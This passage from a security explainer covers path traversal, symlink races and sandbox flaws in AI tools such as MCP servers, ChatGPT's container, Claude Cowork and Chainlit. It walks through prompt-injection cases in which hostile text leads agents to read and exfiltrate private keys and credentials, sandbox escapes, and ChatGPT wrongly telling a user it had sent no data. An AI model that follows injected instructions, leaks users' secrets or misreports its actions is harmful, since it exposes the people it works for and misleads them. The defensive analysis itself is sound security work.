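5. It returned the original path, and the server opened it and followed the link to `/etc/sudoers`.

The attacker could put the link in the allowed directory or, because of the prefix flaw, in a new directory next to it. In Beber's test, a user with few rights created `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil` and placed the link there, while Claude ran on behalf of a more privileged user. Together, the two flaws let a user who could not write to the allowed directory reach any file that the server's account could open. Beber then ran code by exploiting the ability to write files.

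At one point Claude noticed that a directory didn't match the server's list of allowed directories and commented that this might be a security vulnerability, but it had already accessed the directory.

### When the file changes after the check

Even the five-step check at the start can fail, because another program can change what the path refers to after step 3 resolves it and before step 5 opens the file. Programmers call this a TOCTOU race, for "time of check to time of use".

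GCVE's *GHSA-2M67-CXXQ-C3H8* (2026) describes one in ZeptoClaw, a personal AI assistant that is meant to work only inside a workspace directory. An attack on a file called `reports/q1.txt` in that workspace would go like this:

| Order | ZeptoClaw | The attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves the path and finds it inside the workspace | |
| 2 | | Replaces the `reports` directory with a link to a directory elsewhere |
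| 3 | Opens `reports/q1.txt` and follows the new link | |

The gap between checking a path and opening the file may last well under a millisecond, but an attacker can repeat the swap thousands of times and needs to succeed only once. The attacker must be able to change files in the workspace while the check is running. That would be hard on an ordinary website, but an AI agent often runs code in the same directory that its file tools use, and code influenced by an attacker could do the swapping. Checking the path a second time only shortens the gap. To close it, the program has to have the kernel enforce the boundary while it opens the file.

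ZeptoClaw's check could overlook a link whose target did not exist. An attacker could create such a link inside the workspace, wait for the check to pass, and then create the missing target outside the workspace. As with the Filesystem server's faulty error handling, the check went wrong because something did not exist yet.

The other problem was hard links. A hard link is a second name for a file, equivalent to the first, so there is no target to resolve. If a file outside the workspace has a second name inside it, that name passes every test in the five-step check, and the program reads or changes the outside file. GCVE rates this as the least likely of the three. Hard links can't cross between file systems, and most Linux distributions stop users from creating hard links to other people's files unless they can already read and write them.

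### How far does each mistake reach?

Some of these flaws exposed one neighbouring folder and others exposed every file the process could read. The CVSS scores reflect this only roughly:

| Flaw | What an attacker could reach | Main conditions | CVSS score (version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI, cache | Files in neighbouring directories whose names start with `cache` | An ordinary account | 4.3 (3.1) |
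| Filesystem MCP server, prefix | Neighbouring directories with the same prefix, for reading and writing | A way to make the model call the tool | 7.3 (4.0) |
| Claude Code | Directories with the same prefix as the working directory | Such a directory, and untrusted text in the model's input | 7.7 (4.0), 9.1 (3.x) |
| text-generation-webui, uploaded link | Any file the process could read | No login | 6.2 (3.1) |
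| Gradio, FileExplorer | Any file the process could read | An app without a login | 7.5 (3.1), 8.7 (4.0) |
| Gradio on Windows | Any file the process could read | Python 3.13 or later | 7.5 (3.1) |
| Open WebUI, terminal proxy | Restricted addresses on the terminal server | An ordinary account | 7.7 (3.1) |
| ZeptoClaw | Files outside the workspace, for reading and writing | A way to change files in the workspace | 8.8 (4.0) |

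Versions 3 and 4 of CVSS use different formulas, so only scores from the same version are comparable. The Gradio FileExplorer flaw's score rises by more than a point from the change of version alone.

The first three rows describe the same missing separator. Open WebUI's low score makes sense, because its flaw allowed only reading, required an account and worked only if a suitably named directory existed. The critical rating of 9.1 for Claude Code in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) seems too high for a flaw that needed both a matching directory and a way to feed text to the model. Most users also received the fix through Anthropic's automatic updates.

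The CVSS 3.1 scores for text-generation-webui and Gradio differ only because the scorers treated the first flaw as local and the second as exploitable over a network. They may have treated the first as local because people usually run text-generation-webui on their own computers, but according to its description, an attacker can read files through the web interface without logging in. For a copy that other machines can reach, Gradio's score of 7.5 would be fairer.

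FileExplorer's score, on the other hand, is based on an app that helps the attacker. The component only passes the path to a function the app's developer wrote. The visitor can read any file the process can if that function opens and displays the file, but learns almost nothing if it only counts the selected files.

The way a program handles a file after opening it can also limit what a flaw exposes. text-generation-webui had another traversal flaw, fixed in version 4.3. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35483* (2026), an attacker could name files anywhere on the server, but the program returned the full text only of `.jinja` template files. From `.yaml` files, which often hold settings, it returned the value of a single key.

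## Who controls the path when a language model makes the call?

In the ChatGPT case, zer0dac edited the path in the request, and the server received the edited path. An MCP server on a developer's laptop may never receive a request from a stranger, but a stranger can still choose which file the server opens by writing text that a model later reads.

### Three routes to a file name

| Route | Who supplies the path | What the model decides | Which code must check it |
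|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Whoever sends the request | Nothing | The endpoint that opens the file |
| Name of an uploaded file | Whoever sends the upload | Nothing | The code that saves the upload |
| Tool argument | The writer of text that the model reads | Whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments | The MCP server's code for that tool |

Attackers can exploit the flaws in Gradio's FileExplorer and Open WebUI's cache by sending requests directly to the application. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that other programs on the same machine may also be able to contact a local MCP server directly. If the server accepts web requests, a web page may reach it too, through DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name starts pointing to the visitor's own computer. A script on the page can then send tool calls with any arguments, without involving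 a model.

An upload request carries the file's name separately from its contents. A browser takes the name from the user's disk, where file names can't contain a slash, so a user who uploads a stranger's file won't normally trigger a traversal. But an attacker who sends the request from a script can put `../` in the name. The code that saves the upload has to check the name or, more simply, replace it with one of its own.

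An uploaded file can also contain paths. A glTF file, which describes a 3D model, can list its textures as separate files to load. A tool may confirm that the glTF file itself is in the right directory, then pass it to a library that opens whatever the file lists. Attackers rarely need this method. Only 6 of the 150 flaws that *My Credentials, Please* confirmed in MCP servers required a specially built file.

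Tool arguments are the route that language models have added. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to look through the open issues on a public project:

1. A stranger has written an issue that contains instructions for the agent, presented as steps for reproducing a bug. One of them names a file outside the project.
2. The model reads the issue and follows the instructions. It picks a tool and writes the arguments, including the stranger's path.
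3. The client sends the call to the MCP server, perhaps after asking the developer to approve it.
4. The server opens the file at that path.

The model could ignore the issue or change the path, but nothing guarantees that it will. The client is also unlikely to catch the problem. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four applications that use MCP, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, and found that they ran the tool the model had chosen, with the model's arguments, without independently checking either.

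If a server relies on the client to check the path, the path may never be checked. *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), an individual contributor's IETF draft and not an agreed standard, describes the problem as mutual, with the application trusting the server to limit what its tools do and the server trusting the application to send it safe values.

The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). This makes sense because a client often can't determine which arguments will become paths. For example, the mcp-architect server joined a project ID, which the client handled as ordinary text, to the name of its storage directory. *My Credentials, Please* reports that a crafted ID made the server write a file outside that directory.

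### What the user approves

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the arguments first. Li and Gao found that applications ask for confirmation by default but also offer an auto-run mode that skips it. An application may also collapse its display of a call, which hides the arguments.

Even a user who reads every argument gets less protection than they might expect. Their approval only tells the client to send the call. It doesn't change which files the server can read, because a local MCP server normally runs under the user's own account and can already read everything the user can. If the user approves a call to read `notes/today.md` and that path is a symbolic link to a private key, the kernel still lets the server open the key.

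Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, part of the Claude Code documentation, also distinguishes permission settings, which determine whether a call runs, from isolation, which limits what the call can reach. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and confines only shell commands, while local MCP servers run with the user's full access, according to Anthropic's guide to the feature. A user could stop shell commands from reading their private keys and still have an MCP server that can read them.

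The protocol doesn't confine the server either. Local servers usually exchange messages with the client through standard input and output, and the Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that this connection is not a sandbox. Anyone who wants a server to run with reduced rights has to isolate it themselves.

An MCP client can give a server a list of "roots", the directories relevant to the user's work. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes these as informational guidance, and the protocol doesn't enforce them as a boundary. The July 2026 version of the specification deprecates roots, which few clients had adopted, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging*.

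Developers are now supposed to pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration. The choice matters for security because the model fills in tool parameters, so a directory passed in one can't limit what the model may ask for. The server can restrict the model to a directory set in its configuration, provided that it checks every path against that directory.

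### Filesystem capability laundering

In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), Huang and colleagues named this gap "filesystem capability laundering". A tool launders filesystem capability when attacker-steered arguments can reach files beyond those that the tool's contract and deployment justify. The contract is the tool's name, description and argument format. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch settings and the workspace the user intended.

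The formal version compares two sets:

```
Reach(t) = every effect in E(t, a), for every a in A(t)

t launders filesystem capability when Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)
```

Here *t* is a tool and *a* is one set of arguments for it. E(t, a) lists each file the call acts on, paired with the action, such as "`readme.md`, read". The file in each pair is the one the call actually reaches, so a symbolic link counts as its target.

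A(t) is the set of arguments that an attacker can bring about through material the model reads. Reach(t) is the set of all their effects, so it contains everything the attacker can do to files through this tool. B(t; d) is the set of pairs that the contract and the deployment *d* justify. The symbol ⊈ means "is not contained in", so Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d) holds if even one pair in Reach(t) is missing from B(t; d).

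A tool can meet this definition through path traversal, but the definition also covers a tool whose code has no base directory. Because B depends on the deployment, the same code can launder capability on one machine and not on another.

A tool can read an unjustified file without returning its contents. Huang and colleagues define disclosure separately, as a case where the tool reads such a file and its contents appear word for word in the response. Their tests begin at the tool call and assume that the agent makes it, so they don't measure how often a model would follow the attacker's text.

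### Two calls to Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's Git MCP server lets a model work with Git repositories. When someone stages a file, Git copies its current contents into an internal database, ready for the next commit. A staged diff shows how the staged files differ from the last commit, so it includes the full text of any newly added text file.

Before version 2026.1.14, the server's `git_add` tool staged files with two lines of code:

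```python
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)
repo.index.add(files)
```

The model supplies both `repo_path`, the repository's location, and `files`, the list of files to stage. The server didn't check that the files were inside the repository. GitPython, the library that staged them, didn't check this for relative paths either, so it accepted a path containing `../` and read the file into Git's database.

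Suppose the repository is in `/home/ana/shop`, and Ana keeps a private key in `/home/ana/keys/deploy.txt`. Hostile text in an issue leads the model to make two calls (CVE-2026-27735):

| Call | Path arguments | What the server does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git_add` | The repository, and `../keys/deploy.txt` | Copies the key into Git's database | A confirmation |
| `git_diff_staged` | The repository | Compares the staged files with the last commit | The full text of the key |

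Neither call looks like theft, because the first reads the key but returns only a confirmation, and the second returns the key but has no suspicious path in it. If the client asked Ana to approve the diff, she would see an ordinary request to look at changes. She might notice the `../` in the earlier call, but it could be one entry in a long list of files.

Huang and colleagues ran this sequence on the old version, with a fake credential as the target. Without a sandbox, the diff returned the credential. They then repeated the test in a sandbox that limited the server to the repository and the files it needed to run. Staging and viewing an ordinary file still worked, but the attack failed with a permission error.

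After the diff, the key is in the model's context, but the attacker doesn't have it yet. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes one way it could get out, through a later commit and push. That would upload the key to the project's host, where anyone could read it if the project is public. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 6.4 (CVSS 4.0), which seems reasonable for a flaw that depends on hostile text, two calls and a way to get the result out.

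The fixed version passes the staging to Git's own command-line program, which refuses files outside the repository.

But the value of a check against the repository depends on which directory is chosen as the repository. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes an earlier flaw in the same server. The server's `git_init` tool would turn any directory into a repository, including `.ssh`, where users commonly keep private keys (CVE-2025-68143). The keys would then be inside a repository, so staging them would have passed a check that compared each file with `repo_path`.

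The server needed to compare `repo_path` with a value that the model hadn't supplied. Users could provide one by naming a repository with the `--repository` setting when they launched the server, but Cyata found that the code never compared the two.

### Is a tool that reads any path flawed?

For some file-reading tools, opening whatever file the call names is not a flaw, because reading files is their purpose. *VIPER-MCP* doesn't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is a privileged operation, such as running shell commands.

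The same conclusion follows from the definition of laundering. If a user installs a general file tool and authorises it for the whole disk, B contains every file, so there is nothing outside it for an attacker to reach. An attacker could still use prompt injection to steal a private key. The mistake would be giving that much access to an agent that reads strangers' text, because the tool's code would have no boundary to enforce.

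The objection is much weaker for `git_add`. Git itself refuses to stage files from outside a repository, so users have no reason to expect this tool to, whatever the server's settings. For `git_init`, the objection's strength depends more on the deployment, because the command is meant to create repositories in new places. If the user has confined the server to one project, turning `.ssh` into a repository clearly exceeds what they allowed. If no directory is configured, it's harder to say what the user agreed to.

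Anthropic was slow to treat the missing checks as a vulnerability. Cyata reported the unchecked `repo_path` and `git_init` in June 2025, and a day later Anthropic marked the report "informative". Anthropic reopened it in July, after Cyata showed that an attacker could also delete files and run code. Three CVEs followed in December, including one for the unchecked path itself (CVE-2025-68145), so the missing path check was eventually recognized as a vulnerability in its own right.

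Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the project's example servers as educational and not ready for production, and says their repository isn't eligible for vulnerability reports. That is a fair warning about quality, but it doesn't tell users that a server pointed at one repository may read the rest of their disk.

Many cases are less clear than the Git server's. *My Credentials, Please* treats launch settings, documented workspace directories and existing containment checks as strong evidence of what a developer intended. A hardcoded base directory is weaker evidence, because it may only be the program's default storage location. A tool's name is weaker still. The name `read_build_log` suggests that the tool reads only build logs, but those can be almost anywhere, so its developer may have meant it to accept any path.

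For the paper's 150 confirmed flaws, a language model drafted each tool's boundary, and the researchers' software widened it to cover files the tool evidently needed. The tests show that the tools overstepped these boundaries and that a sandbox could enforce them. They can't show that the tools' developers or users would have drawn the same boundaries, and the researchers didn't measure how often the boundaries were right. Some of the 150 flaws may therefore be cases where the tool was working as intended.

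### Why a refusal can't replace a check

Models sometimes decline to fetch a private key, or change a suspicious argument before making the call. *VIPER-MCP*, which tests servers by prompting an agent, handles this by rewording the prompt and trying again, using feedback from the server to see how far the last attempt got. An attacker with a copy of the server and access to the same model could rehearse in the same way, and would need to publish only the wording that worked.

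Telling the model to be careful helps somewhat. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studied attacks in which one MCP server influences calls to another. Instructing the models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the attacks' success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents would behave. A correct containment check, by contrast, rejects the same paths whichever model makes the call.

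A more cautious model would still lack information that the server has. It can't tell from the path `reports/latest.txt` whether the file is a symbolic link, and it may not have the user's list of allowed directories. In Beber's test of the Filesystem server, Claude identified a directory as outside the allowed list only after accessing it. A model also can't refuse a call that doesn't pass through it, such as one from a web page that contacts a local server directly. With ChatGPT, a story about a deleted file overcame the model's reluctance, and the endpoint behind it had no effective check.

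The model's judgement still matters even with containment checks. If a project keeps its passwords in a `.env` file inside the repository, a server limited to that repository will still read the file when hostile text leads the model to request it. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says systems that use MCP still need input validation and authorisation, but warns that established defences don't adequately address the new risks from agents.

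## When does reading a file inside a sandbox do harm?

Reading a file inside a sandbox often does no harm. Many AI products have a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs, so their users can already run code in the sandbox. That code can list and read most of the files there, so a user gains nothing if a flaw in the download endpoint returns one of those files to them.

An attacker's gain is therefore the difference between two sets of files:

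```
gain = files the flaw can return − files the attacker could already read
```

zer0dac fetched `/etc/passwd` through ChatGPT's download endpoint, probably from their own container. Their own code could almost certainly read that file already, so they gained nothing. An attacker gains more if the endpoint can open files that the user's code can't, or if the attacker is someone other than the user, because an outsider can't normally read anything in the sandbox. The harm depends on what the extra files contain and whether their contents can reach the attacker.

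### Figueroa's exploration of ChatGPT's container

Marco Figueroa, who manages bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, came across ChatGPT's file system in May 2024, when he asked for help with some Python code and got an error about a missing directory. The error made him suspect that his code was running on a real machine, so he started asking for directory listings.

According to the account 0DIN published that November, Figueroa uploaded a small Python script to `/mnt/data`, had ChatGPT run it, moved it to another directory and listed that directory to confirm the move. He also looked through the configuration files in a folder called `.openai_internal`. He did this by asking in plain English and didn't need path traversal, because ChatGPT was running ordinary code with the sandbox's normal permissions.

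Figueroa hoped for a reward of up to $20,000, then read the bounty rules and found that his discovery was out of scope. OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded findings confined to the sandbox. Anyone who thought they had run code outside it had to include the output of a command that prints the kernel version. A version dated 2016 or an account named `sandbox` meant that they were still inside.

Figueroa disagreed with the rule. In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, he called the access "a pure design flaw" and predicted that what people learned inside the container would eventually help someone break out of it. OpenAI replied that it didn't consider any of this a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour. It also said his research contained technical inaccuracies, which the article doesn't identify.

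OpenAI has the better argument about ordinary system files. Knowing what software the sandbox runs could help someone trying to escape it, but anyone who can run code there can find that out, and OpenAI can't prevent it without severely limiting the feature. A sandbox's security shouldn't depend on keeping its contents secret. Figueroa's worry is more convincing for files that the user's code doesn't need. If OpenAI leaves internal scripts or settings in the container, it should expect strangers to study them.

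In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty programme, for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent and leaks their sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. Flaws that give users access to data beyond their permissions belong in the older security programme. By November 2026, the security programme paid up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 before bonuses for exceptional ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

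Neither OpenAI's March post nor Pogorelec's article mentions the sandbox exclusion. Willison quoted it in November 2024, but it isn't clear whether the exclusion still applies in the same form.

Even the 2024 wording may not cover what zer0dac did. It excludes running code inside the sandbox, but zer0dac altered a request to the download endpoint, which was apparently meant to return only files from `/mnt/data`. Under CWE-22's definition, that is path traversal even if the file contains nothing sensitive. It is best described as a real flaw with almost no reported impact.

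OpenAI was also right to fix it. The flaw was harmless only because the container happened to hold nothing sensitive, and that can change without anyone modifying the endpoint. For example, an engineer might add a configuration file containing a password and have no reason to think about downloads.

Whether such a flaw has a CVE is a poor guide to how serious it is. OpenAI's published policy is that it generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025).

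### An endpoint with more rights than the user's code

In 2024, the news site BleepingComputer tested ChatGPT's sandbox and couldn't access the `/root` folder or `/etc/shadow`, according to Wancore's repost of its article, *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS playbook data*. Linux stores hashed account passwords in `/etc/shadow`, which normally only root can read.

Park's findings suggest that the sandbox's web server had wider permissions than the user's code. If so, a traversal flaw could have returned files that the user's Python code could not open.

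Such files may still not be worth stealing. The scrambled passwords of a temporary container are nearly useless, because few people would have reason to log in to it with a password and OpenAI soon discards it. The web server's own folder would be more interesting because its code could reveal other flaws. If the folder also held a key for talking to OpenAI's backend, the user would have a credential that OpenAI never meant to share, but none of the published accounts describes such a key.

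### Other people's files in the same container

OpenAI lets people build and publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. A GPT contains its creator's instructions and sometimes reference files, which OpenAI calls knowledge. Until May 2024, all the GPTs a user opened shared one container with ordinary ChatGPT, as Embrace The Red's *Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs* explains. Different users had separate containers.

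Suppose Ana uploads a spreadsheet of her finances to ChatGPT, and later that hour she opens a stranger's GPT for planning meals. The stranger could have written instructions for the model to look in `/mnt/data` first, where it could read or overwrite the spreadsheet. Even a perfect containment check would not prevent this, because the spreadsheet is in the directory that the GPT is allowed to use.

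Although users can already read their own sandbox, Ana is still at risk because the person who stands to gain is the GPT's creator. The creator still needed a way to collect the data. Check Point Research notes that GPT creators officially can't see other people's conversations. When a GPT sends data to an outside service in the normal way, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and asks for approval. Overwriting the spreadsheet wouldn't have required a way to collect data, and Ana might have gone back to ChatGPT and analysed figures the GPT had changed.

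Embrace The Red reported the flaw in early November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but then didn't answer questions about its progress. The blog published the details after more than 90 days, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024. Treating this as a security problem is consistent with OpenAI's later answer to Figueroa, because he had looked around a container that OpenAI had given him, while a malicious GPT could reach files that its creator had no right to see.

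Users could also read a GPT creator's knowledge files, because ChatGPT copied them into the user's container when the GPT ran code. Figueroa got the knowledge files of 0DIN's own GPT by asking ChatGPT to zip them for download.

OpenAI treats this as documented behaviour. Its interface for building GPTs warns creators that users can download the files if the code interpreter is on. Figueroa objected that organisations had put confidential material into GPTs without realising that others could get it out. The warning means that OpenAI did not break a promise, but it does not protect a company whose employee missed it. Even when a sandbox has only one user, that user can read files that belong to the company.

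Sharing a conversation could have a similar effect. Figueroa found that a recipient could open a file from a shared conversation using a different account. His evidence is a single screenshot, so it's hard to know how widely this worked. The user had at least chosen to share the conversation, though perhaps without thinking of the file as part of it.

OpenAI's bounty programme has rated a possible leak between users far more seriously than Figueroa's findings. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving a ChatGPT answer during ordinary use that seemed to contain a stranger's medical data. The programme first closed a report of this as not reproducible, but later reopened it, gave it the top priority and paid $2,000. OpenAI said it had fixed an underlying issue but didn't confirm that the data was real or belonged to another user. The case doesn't involve a sandbox file, but it shows that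 the severity of a flaw depends heavily on whose data it may expose.

### Folders mounted from the user's computer

Some products run the sandbox on the user's own computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran code only this way, inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system and file system. To work on the user's documents, Cowork mounts a folder from the real computer, which makes it appear in the VM's file system. A program in the VM that opens a file in that folder opens the user's actual file.

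According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the VM can access nothing on the computer except the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. `/etc/passwd` in this VM is as worthless as it was in ChatGPT's container. But a read in the mounted folder may return contracts, payroll records or anything else the user keeps there. Selecting a folder for one project exposes much less than selecting the whole documents folder.

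The VM also doesn't confine every tool the agent uses. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of it, partly because some need to interact with programs on the host, such as databases. A path traversal flaw in one of those servers would therefore expose files on the user's computer. A user who knows that Cowork runs in a VM could easily assume those files are protected.

In July 2026, two security companies published attacks on Claude Cowork's isolation. Armadin gained full control of the VM on Windows and removed its network restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Accomplish AI reached files across a Mac, including private keys and cloud credentials, from inside the VM, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*.

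Anthropic told Armadin that its attack wasn't a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. For reading files, this is a good answer. A program that already runs under the user's account can read the user's documents without Cowork, so it gains very little from the attack by the measure at the start of this section.

The reply is weaker on concealment. Armadin pointed out that security software has difficulty monitoring activity inside a VM, and Anthropic acknowledges this in its account of Cowork. An attacker who already has a foothold might therefore find the VM useful for hiding.

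The same reply wouldn't work for Accomplish AI's attack, which began inside the VM. The researchers connected one folder and sent Claude a short message, and Claude then read and wrote files far outside that folder. The message came from the researchers themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that hidden text in a document would have had the same effect. But the attack gained a lot of access, because the VM was supposed to keep those files out of reach.

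Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a direct fix. It had given the same label to Cyata's first report on the Git server, which still led to three CVEs later. Newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but The Next Web reports that people who run it locally remain exposed unless they harden their settings.

OpenAI has also rejected a report about a sandbox on the user's machine. In February 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors on behalf of researchers, told OpenAI about a way to bypass the sandbox of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour, then rejected the report in April as outside the scope of its bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it doesn't accept bounties and asked when a fix would come. A bounty's scope determines what a company will pay for, and flaws outside it can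 still hurt users.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

Reading a file that contains a password or key can give an attacker access to another system. The harm depends on what the credential allows. If the package-proxy password that Willison found in ChatGPT's container worked only for installing packages, an attacker gained nothing by reading it, because code in the container could install packages anyway. A key to a customer database, stored in the same place, would expose the customers' data.

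In Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials outside the VM, in the computer's own credential store. The VM gets a token with reduced rights that lasts one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's other logins. A file read that exposed the token would still do harm, but the harm would be limited and temporary. This protection depends on the VM staying isolated from the computer, as Accomplish AI's attack on the Mac version showed.

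By default, Claude Code runs directly on the developer's computer, where cloud credentials are often stored in a plain file in the home directory. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this risk by emailing a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

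This test did not require path traversal, because Claude had permission to read the file, and the employee had typed the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the outgoing connection. When switched on, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows file reads but blocks network access by default. By itself, it would have left the credentials readable and relied on the network block to keep them from being sent out.

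### A way for the data to leave

Most of the files in a sandbox belong to its user, and the product has to read them to do its job. Harm occurs when their contents reach someone else. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's code-execution environment so that it couldn't contact the internet directly, which made malicious prompts much less dangerous because there was nowhere to send the data.

The hidden route that Check Point Research reported on 30 March 2026 got around this barrier. It could carry messages, uploaded files and the model's own conclusions. The conclusions may be the most valuable, because they give a thief the important points of a long contract without reading it.

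Check Point demonstrated this with a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, and ChatGPT gave an assessment. Meanwhile, an outside server received the patient's name and the assessment. ChatGPT displayed no warning, and when the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said no. Check Point explains that the model assumed the environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise the transfer.

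The same route let an attacker send commands into the container and get the results back. Figueroa's findings were harmless because he could run code only in his own container and learn only about his own files. An attacker using this route could run code in another user's container and learn about that user's files.

The attack worked only if the victim pasted in a prompt from elsewhere or opened a malicious GPT. Check Point argues that this isn't much of an obstacle, since people routinely copy prompts that promise better results. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before Check Point published.

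Data can also leave through a connection that the sandbox is supposed to allow. In January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to an attack by the security company Prompt Armor. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to read other files and send them to an attacker's account through a domain on Cowork's approved list. Claude read only files in the folder the user had connected. Anthropic, which wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," has closed the route.

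Some newer products, such as ChatGPT Work, deliberately give code internet access. An attacker who gets that code to read a sensitive file may not need to find a hidden route for sending the contents out of the sandbox.

### The same read in four deployments

The code execution feature in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, is close to the harmless case. Each session has its own container on Anthropic's servers, with a temporary file system and no access to the user's computer. Anthropic says its main concern there is protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers apart.

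Cloud agents that keep working for days or weeks are harder to rank. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents called dots, each with its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. That computer may never access the user's laptop, but it could collect many of the user's documents over time. It may therefore hold more valuable data than a VM on a laptop with one small folder mounted, so the middle two rows below could easily be swapped.

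| Deployment | Example | What a file read can expose | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated container for one user's session | Code execution in claude.ai | System files, and what the user uploaded or created in that session | Storage shared with other parties, or an endpoint with more rights than the user's code |
| Cloud agent with its own computer | OpenAI's dots | Files from ongoing work, including any copied from connected apps | Login tokens or cookies stored on the same computer |
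| VM on a personal computer, with mounted folders | Claude Cowork when run locally | Everything in the folders the user has connected | A break in the VM's isolation, or a flawed MCP server running outside it |
| Agent running directly on a personal computer | Claude Code without its sandbox | Any file the user's account can read, often including private keys and cloud credentials | Unrestricted network access |

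## How does one file read lead to other services?

A company that offers a chatbot to its staff or customers usually runs one server program for all of them. That program holds the credentials it needs to log in to databases, cloud storage and a language model. A visitor who reads those credentials through a file-read flaw can then use those systems directly, without needing the flaw again.

Researchers have described in detail how an attacker could go from reading a file to reaching other services through three AI products: Chainlit, gitlab-mcp and Smithery. Each attack began with a path that an outsider could choose, and a few common mistakes determined how far the attacker could get.

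### What an AI backend keeps in its environment

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *ChainLeak*, a report from the security company Zafran, point out that a model may ask for a tool call but the backend server carries it out, with the server's own rights. If a chatbot answers questions about orders, its backend needs access to the orders database, wherever the model runs. A typical backend might hold these secrets:

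| Secret | What the server uses it for | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Paying for calls to a language model | Run up bills, as Guan warned about NLWeb's exposed keys |
| Cloud credentials | Storing users' files | Read or change anything else the credentials cover |
| Database address, often including a password | Saving conversations | Log in, if the database accepts connections from them |
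| Session-signing key | Recognising genuine login tokens | Forge a token for another user |
| Access token for another service | Acting for a person or team there | Act as that person or team |

Some of these tokens grant broad access. Pluto Security, which studied the MCP server for the software-building service CircleCI, notes that a CircleCI token can start build jobs and read their logs. Assured (2026), a cybersecurity publication, adds that quick prototypes tend to become real services and demos stay running, so some of these secrets are probably on servers that nobody maintains.

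Developers commonly pass secrets to a program in environment variables. This keeps them out of the source code and suits containers, because the same software can start with different settings in different places. But Linux makes the environment a process started with readable as a file, `/proc/self/environ`. Here `self` refers to whichever process opens the file, so an attacker who makes a server open it gets that server's variables, including any secrets in them.

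File permissions help little here, because a process can normally read its own environment from `/proc/self/environ` whatever account it runs under. Linux generates this file's contents on demand and reports its size as zero, so a program that sends only as many bytes as the reported size returns nothing. Chainlit and gitlab-mcp read to the end of the file, so they return its contents.

### Chainlit: a field that the browser should not have set

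Chainlit is an open-source Python framework for building chatbots, with about 700,000 downloads a month. A developer can attach "elements", such as images or PDFs, to a message. If an element has a path, the server copies the file at that path into the current user's session files, and the browser downloads the copy by its ID.

A custom element lets the developer show something of their own in the chat, such as a form. The browser saves the form's state by sending the element back to the server. Reduced to its logic, the code that received it worked like this:

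```python
def save_element(session, data):         # data comes from the browser
    if data["type"] != "custom":
        raise ValueError("wrong type")
    element = Element(**data)            # accepts every field, including path
    if element.path:
        session.copy_file(element.path)  # meant for the developer's own files
```

The server checked only the type. A logged-in user could therefore add a `path` to the data, and the server would copy the file at that path into the user's session (CVE-2026-22218). Programmers call this mistake mass assignment, which means that a request can set fields that only the program's own code should set.

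The attacker could then use the ID the server had issued to fetch the copy, as NVD's *CVE-2026-22218 Detail* (2026) explains. The download endpoint took an ID instead of a path, but this didn't prevent the attack because the attacker had already chosen the file in the previous step.

Chainlit's developers had already warned in October 2024 that elements had a known flaw that could allow unauthorised file access, and advised against using the feature in production, according to release notes reproduced by NewReleases. This was probably a different flaw, about who could download an element's file, because they planned to fix it with better login cookies.

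What could an attacker do with the 2026 flaw? One target was the key that Chainlit uses to sign login tokens, which it takes from an environment variable. In outline, a token looks like this:

```
token = identity + signature(identity, secret)
```

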